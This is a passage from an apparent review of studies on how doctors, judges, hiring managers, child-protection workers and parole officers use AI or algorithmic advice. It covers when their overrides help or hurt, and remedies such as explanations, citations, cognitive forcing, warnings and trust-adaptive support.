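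The kidney trial shows that doctors can resist bad advice almost perfectly and still do much worse than the AI. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But when participants were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they adopted its answer in only 85 of 178 cases and refused it in the other 93. Even if GPT-5 had been wrong in all 69 cases that participants first got right, keeping all 69 right answers would not have made up for the 93 refusals.

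Other recent trials confirm that language models now help doctors with diagnosis. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose rare diseases with internet search alone or with search plus a specialised model. Among the 76 who finished, accuracy was 28% with search alone and 49% with the model. The physicians who used the model also reported high confidence in 66% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27% in the other group.

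In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among the mid-level physicians and from 59% to 83% among the senior ones. The physicians saw each case twice, so some of the gain may have come from a second look.

The average benefit across studies is smaller. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Feuerriegel, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians, in which language models improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), another meta-analysis, by Wang and colleagues, also found an average benefit on several measures of diagnosis, but with a substantial risk of bias. Both averages compare doctors who had a model with doctors who didn't, so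 they are evidence of augmentation but don't show whether doctors with a model do better than the model alone.

Doctors with a language model now usually beat doctors without one, which is a change since 2024, but they did not beat the model alone in any of the four studies in the table. This fits the reversal that Vaccaro and colleagues found, because the AI is increasingly the stronger of the two. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies of earlier models in which expert physicians still did much better than the AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) treats this as a problem for the next few years, but on written cases doctors already lose more by rejecting correct AI advice than they gain by correcting wrong advice.

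This result may not hold at the bedside. Goh and colleagues stress that clinicians had selected and summarised the information in the study's cases. The model "alone" was therefore working from other doctors' interviews, examinations and judgement about what mattered. A doctor who has met the patient may know things the model doesn't, and so may be right more often when the model is wrong.

Doctors and AI may be able to complement each other more in planning treatment than in diagnosis. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025, updated 2026) reports a study in which 101 generalist physicians wrote plans for cases that real doctors had sent to specialists for advice. Physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than without it, but still worse than leading models alone. They often left out valuable recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Wu and colleagues calculate that including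 those recommendations would have produced better plans than either the physicians' or the model's.

A plan is a list, so a doctor can add the AI's good ideas without giving up their own, whereas changing a diagnosis from "cancer" to "no cancer" means abandoning the first answer. Adding items is especially useful because most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in AI recommendations were omissions. Adding them would help less if the AI often recommended something dangerous.

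### Combining independent answers by rule

If doctors refuse too many good suggestions, one remedy is to have the doctor and the AI answer separately and let a fixed rule, rather than the doctor, combine their answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases from an online platform. Physicians had already submitted 40,762 ranked lists of diagnoses for these cases, and five language models produced lists for the same cases.

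Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis on a doctor's or model's list then got points for its rank: 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight that reflected how accurate that doctor or model had been on other cases. Suppose a doctor and two models have equal weights and each puts a different disease first, but all three put a blood clot in the lung second. The clot gets 1.5 points and each first choice gets 1, so the clot becomes the combined answer even though none of the three put it first.

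Adding a single physician improved the accuracy of every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. When a model failed to list the right diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom chose the same wrong disease. Combining their answers therefore added more support to the right diagnosis than to any one wrong diagnosis, as the work of Steyvers and colleagues would predict.

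The main objection is that the benefit may not last. The models were from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and adding a physician helped the best model least. If a model is rarely wrong when a physician is right, the best weight for the physician's answer might be close to zero. The platform's editors may also have favoured instructive cases over the routine ones common in clinics. Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they found as an upper limit on what clinics could expect.

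When one doctor and one AI give different yes-or-no answers, a rule for combining them has to pick one. Without further information, such as how confident each is, it will always pick the one that's more accurate on average, so the combination does no better than that one alone. Adding more doctors helps but costs more. Zöller and colleagues mention a cheaper arrangement that consults a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the AI or is unsure.

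If a doctor then makes the final decision, the combined answer becomes advice again, and the doctor can refuse it. So the rule avoids the break-even problem only if someone is willing to let it overrule the doctor.

### Sending each case to a doctor or to the AI

Routing avoids disagreement between the doctor and the AI by having only one of them decide each case. In the earlier screening example, the software didn't flag 892 people, one of whom had cancer. A clinic could let the software clear those people and have doctors read only the other 108 X-rays. If doctors read the 892 as well, they could find at most one more cancer, and a doctor with a 2% false alarm rate would recall about 18 healthy people.

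Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most chest X-ray cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, which supports routing. But there is little direct evidence for it. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided the work between people and AI in advance. In those three, the pair outperformed the better partner alone by an average of 0.22, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a substantial loss.

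Routing works only if the AI's score picks out the cases in which the AI is reliable. A new scanner or a different mix of patients could make the score misleading, and nobody would notice because no doctor reads the cleared X-rays. In the example, the one missed cancer is a tenth of all the cancers. A clinic could have doctors read a random sample of cleared cases, but the sample would have to be large to detect errors this rare.

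Another objection is that doctors will lose skills they no longer practise. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health, who raised this worry about AI that can diagnose difficult cases. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, replied that his profession had the same fear about keyhole and robotic surgery, until better technology made many of the old skills unnecessary. This is only partly reassuring, because a doctor who takes over when the software fails will need the skills that routing leaves unused.

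### Separating the roles

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol propose three ways to divide radiology work between doctors and AI, one of which is routing, as RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes. In the arrangement they call "AI-first", the AI prepares the background from the patient's records and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the one they call "doctor-first", the radiologist interprets the image and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. Earlier, these terms described a doctor and an AI answering the same question, but here the two do different jobs.

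One argument is that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, so it's better not to make them choose in every case. A hospital could also decide whether the AI or the radiologist goes first, depending on its needs. For example, a trauma centre might have the AI review chest X-rays first overnight, and have radiologists go first when they're teaching trainees.

Rajpurkar and Topol made this proposal in an editorial and call for pilot programmes to test it. Giving the AI and the doctor separate jobs also doesn't stop the AI's errors from affecting the doctor's judgement. An AI summary that omits an old scan can mislead a radiologist as badly as a wrong diagnosis, and may be harder to question because it doesn't look like advice. When the AI drafts the report, a radiologist still has to check it.

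Separation also gives up the benefit that Zöller and colleagues measured, which came from having a doctor and an AI answer the same question independently. A second answer is worth the doctor's time if the doctor is often right when the AI is wrong, and the problem is then how to use it. If that almost never happens, the doctor's time is better spent on work that the AI can't do.

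## What helps people tell good AI advice from bad?

A remedy can make a doctor more accurate without making the doctor a better judge of advice. Our invented doctor switches to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right, and in 30% of the cases where only the doctor is right. Suppose a new display makes the AI more persuasive, and both rates rise by 20 points, to 80% and 50%. The doctor now gets 81 of the 100 cases right instead of 79, but only because the AI is right in 20 of their 30 disagreements. If the AI were right in 10 of the 30, the doctor would get two fewer cases right with the new display than without it.

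The gap between the two rates is 30 percentage points with either display. The new display increased reliance but did not improve discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. A remedy that improves discrimination widens the gap.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Across the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations of the AI's advice made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. Designers had hoped that a doctor who could see why the software chose a diagnosis would notice faulty reasoning and reject the answer.

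*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI outperform either alone only if it lets the person check the AI's answer. The paper gives the example of a maze. If the AI only reports that there is a way out, the person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If it also draws the path, the person can quickly trace it, and has to solve the maze only when the path runs into a wall. Even an AI that is worse at mazes than the person can then be useful.

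How much an explanation helps also depends on the question. Suppose the AI must choose the nearest of three exits. A path to its chosen exit doesn't show that the other two are further away, so Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. Diagnosis often requires a similar comparison, because signs that fit pneumonia may fit heart failure just as well.

Most explanations instead show which features influenced the AI. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, but the highlights, though accurate, make the wrong answer look reasonable. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead people to reject the answer. These explanations sometimes expose an obvious mistake, such as a diagnosis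 of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung, but most errors are harder to see.

Fok and Weld tested their argument against 29 published results. In five, they judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five, people using AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough without an explanation. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were published. The five successes came from mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks, so they don't show that a doctor can check a diagnosis in the same way.

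### Pointing to part of an image

A mark on an X-ray lets the doctor partly check the advice by looking again at the marked area. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis and sometimes a mark showing where the abnormality was. The marks improved the accuracy of doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7%, which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance.

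All the advice in this experiment was right. A doctor who accepted every suggestion without looking at the X-ray would have got a perfect score, so the result can't show whether the marks helped doctors check the advice or just made it more convincing.

Another experiment, with 220 American doctors in 2022, included wrong advice in about a quarter of the cases. Some doctors saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly supported the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, doctors were correct 93% of the time with the box and 85% with the comparison image. When it was wrong, they were correct 24% and 26% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

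The box therefore seems to have made correct advice more useful without clear harm. The largest benefit was on an X-ray of a broken rib, which fits Fok and Weld's argument if a fracture is hard to find but easy to confirm once someone points to it. But doctors who saw a box agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment had too few wrong suggestions to rule out harm, and no group received advice without an explanation.

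A doctor can also check an explanation, find it correct, and still accept a wrong diagnosis. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes a clinical imaging experiment in which explanations helped when they were as correct as the AI's answer. People did worse when the AI was right but its explanation was full of errors, and correct explanations misled them into agreeing with wrong answers. For example, software might accurately outline a tumour but call it pneumonia. A doctor who looks inside the outline will find a real abnormality, which confirms its location but not its cause.

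### Reasons in prose

A language model can give reasons for any answer, including a wrong one. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, 2025) tested how such reasons affected 257 medical students in China. They call the students' decisions diagnostic, but each question asked which of five drugs to prescribe. Students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Some students, chosen at random, also saw the model's reasons.

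GPT-4o answered 73% of the questions correctly. When it was right, its reasons raised the average probability that students gave to the correct drug from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered that probability from 14.3% to 9.4%. Overall, the reasons raised the average by 3.3 percentage points. With effects of this size, reasons from any AI that is right more than about 44% of the time would raise the average, so the gain isn't evidence that students could tell good reasons from bad ones.

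When only the student or only the AI was right at first, the AI's reasons pushed students towards its answer about equally hard whether it was right or wrong. The reasons raised the student's final probability for the correct drug by 13.9 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.4 points when the AI was wrong. They also made students more certain when the AI was wrong. Khanna and colleagues attribute this to the fluency of language models, which can produce equally smooth arguments for wrong and right answers.

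Showing the AI's uncertainty didn't solve the problem. Some students saw a single recommended drug, while others saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each. Without reasons, students who saw probabilities relied less on the AI. They gave the correct drug a higher probability when the AI was wrong (18.2%, compared with 10.4% for a single recommendation) and a lower one when it was right (85.7%, compared with 89.0%). Adding reasons cut the 18.2% to 11.6%, which removed most of the protection against wrong advice. Khanna and colleagues conclude that reasons do more harm alongside probabilities than alongside a single recommendation, but the difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

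In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. One group had no AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's advice as either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw just the diagnosis.

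Step-by-step reasoning didn't make radiologists more likely to accept wrong answers. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 30% of the time with the reasoning, 31% with the diagnosis alone and 80% with a list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, which discourages doctors from thinking of other diseases.

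The step-by-step group may also have done better because it received better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its accuracy to 80%, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. On the cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, although it did have one in a statistical model that adjusted for the quality of the advice. GPT-4 was wrong about only four cases in the step-by-step format, so the figure of 30% may not hold for other errors.

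The list's poor performance is also a reason for caution in applying the three-exits example to diagnosis. Showing doctors the case for several diagnoses may not help if they can't check the arguments the way they could check a path through a maze.

### Citations that appear to support the answer

A citation should be easier to check. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer from the quotation. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, Chanda and colleagues studied what happens when physicians judge such evidence themselves.

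The language model, CORA, cited passages from guidelines and a textbook. The 46 physicians marked each passage as supporting CORA's answer or not, then decided whether to change their own answers. Chanda and colleagues told them to judge the passages separately from whether they thought CORA was right, and hid the sources' names so that a famous textbook wouldn't sway them.

The rise in accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% came from 110 wrong answers that the physicians corrected, minus 23 right answers that they changed to wrong ones. But how they used the advice depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it:

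| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians who saw no support almost never gave up a right answer, but they also rejected most of CORA's good suggestions. Those who saw support accepted most good suggestions, but gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

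The physicians' judgements of support were only a weak guide to who was right. They saw support in 71% of the cases where only CORA was right and in 48% of the cases where only the physician was right. Under Bayes' rule, seeing support therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Yet physicians were three times as likely to give up their first answer when they saw support (75%) as when they didn't (25%).

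This doesn't prove that supportive citations caused physicians to switch, because Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign how supportive the citations were. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated the passages more generously. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. The RSR of 35%, for example, has an uncertainty range of 17% to 53%.

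The study also cannot show that citations improved accuracy, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. Some of the gain may have come from giving physicians a second chance to answer. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, contradict it or only discuss the same subject. It would also include answers with no citation.

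The danger they describe is still plausible, because a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should indicate whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject, though a language model could get that wrong too.

### Making people think before they accept the advice

Explanations can only help people who think about them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. The paper proposes cognitive forcing, which adds a step to interrupt quick decisions. Doctors already use such steps, including checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

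They tested the idea on 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click a button, answer the question themselves, or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

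When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and raised the share who found the right one from 8% to 27%. Without AI, 49% of people found the right one. Across all questions, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as with immediate advice (56%).

Forcing probably helped people choose better when to ignore the AI, rather than just making them ignore it more often. Ignoring it more often at random would have helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. People without AI were right only 42% of the time overall, so if participants had done so often enough to be right 27% of the time when the AI was wrong, their overall accuracy would have fallen to about 50%, but it didn't fall.

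This benefit may not extend to other tasks. In the experiments with everyday images and criminal defendants discussed earlier, answering first changed how often people relied on the AI but didn't help them choose when to rely on it. Answering first may have worked better in the meal task because people could look at the plate and see that the AI had missed the rice or the bread.

Forcing also has drawbacks. Participants found systems that used it more complex, and tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. A 30-second wait for each X-ray would add 25 minutes to a session of 50. The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people who enjoy demanding mental work to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement (from 2% to 11%). People who enjoy such work less had a smaller gain that could be due to chance (from 3%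 to 6%). Both groups got better at choosing the ingredient to remove.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning takes much less time. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several warnings in a made-up medical task. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed a fictional disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 samples with help from an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of error, then 25 more without the AI.

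In the first experiment, some participants learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was right 80% of the time, and a third group learned nothing about its accuracy. The first two descriptions mean the same thing, but people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the description emphasised errors. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes once they no longer had its help. Earlier work by other researchers on a different task had found no difference between the two descriptions. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced how much of the AI's bias people picked up.

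This protection was limited in the third experiment, where people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

A general warning doesn't identify which suggestions are wrong, so it can help people tell good advice from bad only by prompting them to check. Checking was fairly easy in this task because the cells were visible and the rule was simple. A doctor looking at a faint shadow on a lung may have no similar way to check, and a warning might then just make the doctor more sceptical of all advice. That could do harm in groups like the radiologists who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans and the 223 dermatologists who rated images of skin lesions with a slider. In both experiments, doctors rejected most of the right advice that could have corrected their mistakes.

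More specific information about accuracy doesn't necessarily help either. The prostate radiologists barely changed their behaviour after they learned how their own accuracy compared with the AI's.

### Adapting support to the doctor's trust

If some people need encouragement to accept advice and others need a reason to doubt it, the same message won't suit everyone. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested software that adapts to how much the user trusts it at that moment. Doctors diagnosed 30 artificial cases, and lay people answered 30 school science questions. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again, and learned whether each answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

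These trust ratings predicted whether doctors then accepted the AI's diagnoses. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive version gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Both kinds of explanation improved doctors' and lay people's decisions at those moments. Giving supporting reasons every time worked less well and made the doctors less accurate. Among lay people with high trust, a ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance. A message that the AI was "thinking" did little for lay people with low trust.

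Srinivasan and Thomason then repeated the science questions with a real language model. At moments of low or high trust, people were right 58% of the time with ordinary advice and 68% with adaptive support. With adaptive support, they rejected 44% of right answers when trust was low, compared with 65% with ordinary advice, and accepted 42% of wrong answers when trust was high, compared with 56%.

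Each message on its own only raises or lowers reliance on the AI. The combination can help people tell good advice from bad because it shifts reliance in the direction each person needs. But high trust can be justified, and if the AI is much better than the doctor, arguments against its answers could do more harm than good.

The method also needs information that clinics rarely have. Participants learned the right answer after every question, but a doctor may wait months for it or never find out. Participants also had to report their trust each time. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried instead to infer trust from people's behaviour and the AI's record, their methods were poor at identifying when trust was high or low.

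The results are uncertain because each group had only 20 doctors. The main comparisons also include only moments of low or high trust, and the support may have changed which moments those were. For example, the people who still distrusted the AI after receiving extra explanations may differ from those who distrusted it without them.

### Better judgement or just more reliance?

One rough way to compare these remedies is by the gap from the start of this section, which is the rate at which people follow right advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice. The experiments measured these rates differently, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

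| | Gap without the remedy | Gap with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons, medical students choosing drugs | 10 points | 10 points |
| Cognitive forcing, lay people judging meals | 8 points | 19 points |
| Adaptive support, lay people answering science questions | 17 points | 32 points |
| A citation judged supportive, physicians answering dermatology questions (not randomised) | 26 points | 12 points |

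Cognitive forcing and adaptive support have the best evidence that they help people tell good AI advice from bad, but the figures in the table come from lay people doing tasks far from medicine. The small experiment with doctors is the only sign here that adaptive support can work in diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning may also help doctors, if the benefit to the radiologists came from the explanation and not from GPT-4's better answers.

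The written reasons given to the medical students made them rely on the AI more, but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Showing them probabilities made them rely on it less, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. Warnings reduce reliance on wrong advice, but probably help people tell good advice from bad only when they can easily check the answer. Marks on images make right advice more effective, but nobody has yet shown whether they help doctors reject wrong advice.

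A remedy that only makes doctors rely more on the AI can still benefit patients if the AI is usually right when they disagree. But the hospital would then be deferring more to the AI while appearing to give doctors a better way to check it. As the AI's explanations become more persuasive, doctors will find its remaining errors harder to catch.

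## Do experts outside medicine use algorithmic advice in the same way?

Bail judges, hiring managers, child-protection workers and parole officers also get algorithmic advice that they can overrule. Like doctors, they often overrule it, which seems to improve the decisions of some and worsen those of others. Most of the evidence on these professions comes from real decisions, whereas researchers usually study doctors with stored or written cases. Real decisions have the drawback that the right answer isn't known in advance and sometimes never becomes known.

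### Selective labels

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. An algorithm may recommend release or detention based on the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again. The court finds out whether release was safe only for the defendants the judge releases. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the judge's decision determines which cases have a known outcome, or label.

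Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants. A judge releases 88 of them and overrules the algorithm by detaining the other 12. Of the 88, 18 commit misconduct. Whether the overrides were wise depends on what the 12 would have done:

| If released, the 12 detained defendants would have | Misconduct among the 88 the judge released | Misconduct if all 100 had gone free |
|---|---|---|
| All behaved well | 20% | 18% |
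| All committed misconduct | 20% | 30% |

The court's records would be the same whether the judge had detained 12 harmless people, as in the first row, or had prevented misconduct with every override, as in the second.

Reader studies avoid this problem. It does arise in clinics, where the missing outcomes are mostly those of patients the doctor cleared, whereas in bail cases they are those of people the judge considered dangerous.

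### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Which judge got a case depended largely on chance, so judges on the same shifts faced similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, so their cases show roughly how often defendants in that group commit misconduct when none are jailed. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant in the group had been released.

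Suppose this method estimates that 20 of the 100 defendants in the example would have committed misconduct if released. The judge released 18 of those 20, so only 2 were among the 12 in jail. Jailing 12 defendants at random would have detained 2.4 of them on average, so the judge's overrides were slightly worse than chance.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that a judge didn't look unskilled just for being stricter or more lenient. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so the judges responded to the advice. But they overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

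On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm alone. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The judges had information that the algorithm didn't use, including a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and court staff's notes on matters such as mental illness. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The better and worse judges overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, which suggests that their results differed because of how they used the extra information.

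In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, even though that case provided almost no information about the next defendant.

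These conclusions depend on the estimates of how many detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Without those estimates, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues got similar results with several ways of extending the trend and several definitions of misconduct, which makes the finding more credible. But they didn't compare these judges with judges who had no algorithm, so the study can't show whether the advice improved decisions.

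### Hiring managers

Employers face the same problem of selective labels, because they never learn how well a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test helped firms hire workers who stayed about 15% longer. Managers could overrule its recommendations and draw on what they had learned from interviews and CVs.

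Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with similar pools of applicants and found that those who overruled the test more often hired people who, on average, left sooner. As with most of the judges, extra information didn't make the managers' overrides better than the algorithm's recommendations. However, length of employment is an incomplete measure of a good hire, since a manager might reasonably prefer an excellent worker who leaves after a year to a mediocre one who stays for two.

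### Child-protection workers

Child-protection workers seem to use algorithmic advice better. These workers decide whether to send an investigator to a family when someone reports possible abuse or neglect. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20, based on records such as a family's past contact with child welfare services. For the highest-risk families, a worker needed a supervisor's permission not to investigate.

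The county later discovered that a software fault had turned some inputs into zeros, so some families' scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what happened when workers saw these scores. The fault made this study possible, because researchers could never have deliberately shown workers wrong scores for real children.

Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. More than half of the investigated families with a score that was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. (Selective labels limit this comparison too, because families that nobody visited have no such outcome.)

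Unlike the software, the workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the correct records themselves. A radiologist has no comparable way to look up whether a shadow is cancer.

But the workers didn't necessarily notice that any score was wrong. Someone who ignored the score and judged each family from the call and the records would also have investigated more of the high-risk families. The workers didn't ignore the scores completely, since their decisions matched them more closely after the county introduced them. Without knowing what each worker would have decided before seeing the score, researchers can't tell whether workers corrected bad scores or gave every score limited weight.

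The same researchers re-examined the data in a longer paper with the same main title (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022). They confirmed that workers caught many families whose scores were too low, but warned that the fault hadn't affected families at random, so these families may have differed in other ways. They also found a hint of automation bias when the software wrongly required a supervisor's permission to drop a case. Workers investigated those families more often than similar ones without the requirement, though there were only 41 such cases.

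Randomised trials give stronger evidence. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes one with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. Teams of about five workers discussed each report, and for randomly chosen families they could also see a score for a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history but didn't use the new allegation, which the workers had just heard read aloud.

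Grimon and Mills avoided selective labels by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates a family. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had the score. A broader index of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which was barely statistically significant.

The teams achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Among children with the top score whom nobody investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the group without the tool, but only 0.1 above in the group with it. The teams' notes also mentioned family structure and recent changes more often, which suggests that the score helped them interpret the new allegation in light of the family's past.

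The trial therefore shows augmentation. The evidence for complementarity is weaker, because the law didn't allow a trial in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. Under realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps, the teams still did better than the algorithm alone, but the difference could have been due to chance.

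A second trial also found a benefit. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomly gave supervisors in Northampton County a risk score for some of 4,752 child referrals. With the score, supervisors directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. In Colorado, the score instead helped workers decide which high-scoring children needed an investigation.

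### Parole

Parole officers in Georgia use a risk score from 1 to 10 as advice when deciding how closely to supervise people after prison. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 cases with scores near the cutoffs between recommended supervision levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended in 1,254 cases and lighter supervision in 941. They could consider circumstances that the score left out.

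Within three years, police had arrested 55% of people supervised more strictly than recommended, 63% of those supervised less strictly, and 62% of those whose officer followed the advice. These groups differed in other ways, so Assamidanov and Powell used the random assignment of officers to estimate the effect of the overrides. They concluded that stricter overrides reduced reoffending and that lighter ones made no significant difference.

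This doesn't show that the officers were good at spotting the algorithm's mistakes. If closer supervision reduces reoffending for almost anyone, choosing people for it at random would have helped too. Unlike overruling a diagnosis, which doesn't change whether the patient has the disease, overruling a supervision level changes what happens to the person.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning about bias makes parole decisions fairer. Forty-eight members of the public, not parole officials, decided whether to grant parole to invented candidates. They did this alone, with simulated AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, in varying order. Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, which is unsurprising because the researchers had made the recommendations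 right only half of the time.

The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when participants decided alone, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the chart. Daish and colleagues conclude that the chart made decisions fairer, but participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and gaps due to chance shrink as the number of decisions grows. Someone who treated both groups identically and was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions didn't matter, but the close match between the observed gaps and those expected by chance suggests that the unequal numbers could explain most of the improvement.

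### Patterns that match medicine

Less experienced people follow algorithms more closely in both child protection and radiology. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that newer hotline workers' decisions matched the risk score more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. In the mammography experiment with fake AI grades, the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to accept wrong advice. This doesn't prove that experience itself makes people more independent in either field, because those who stay in a job may differ from those who leave.

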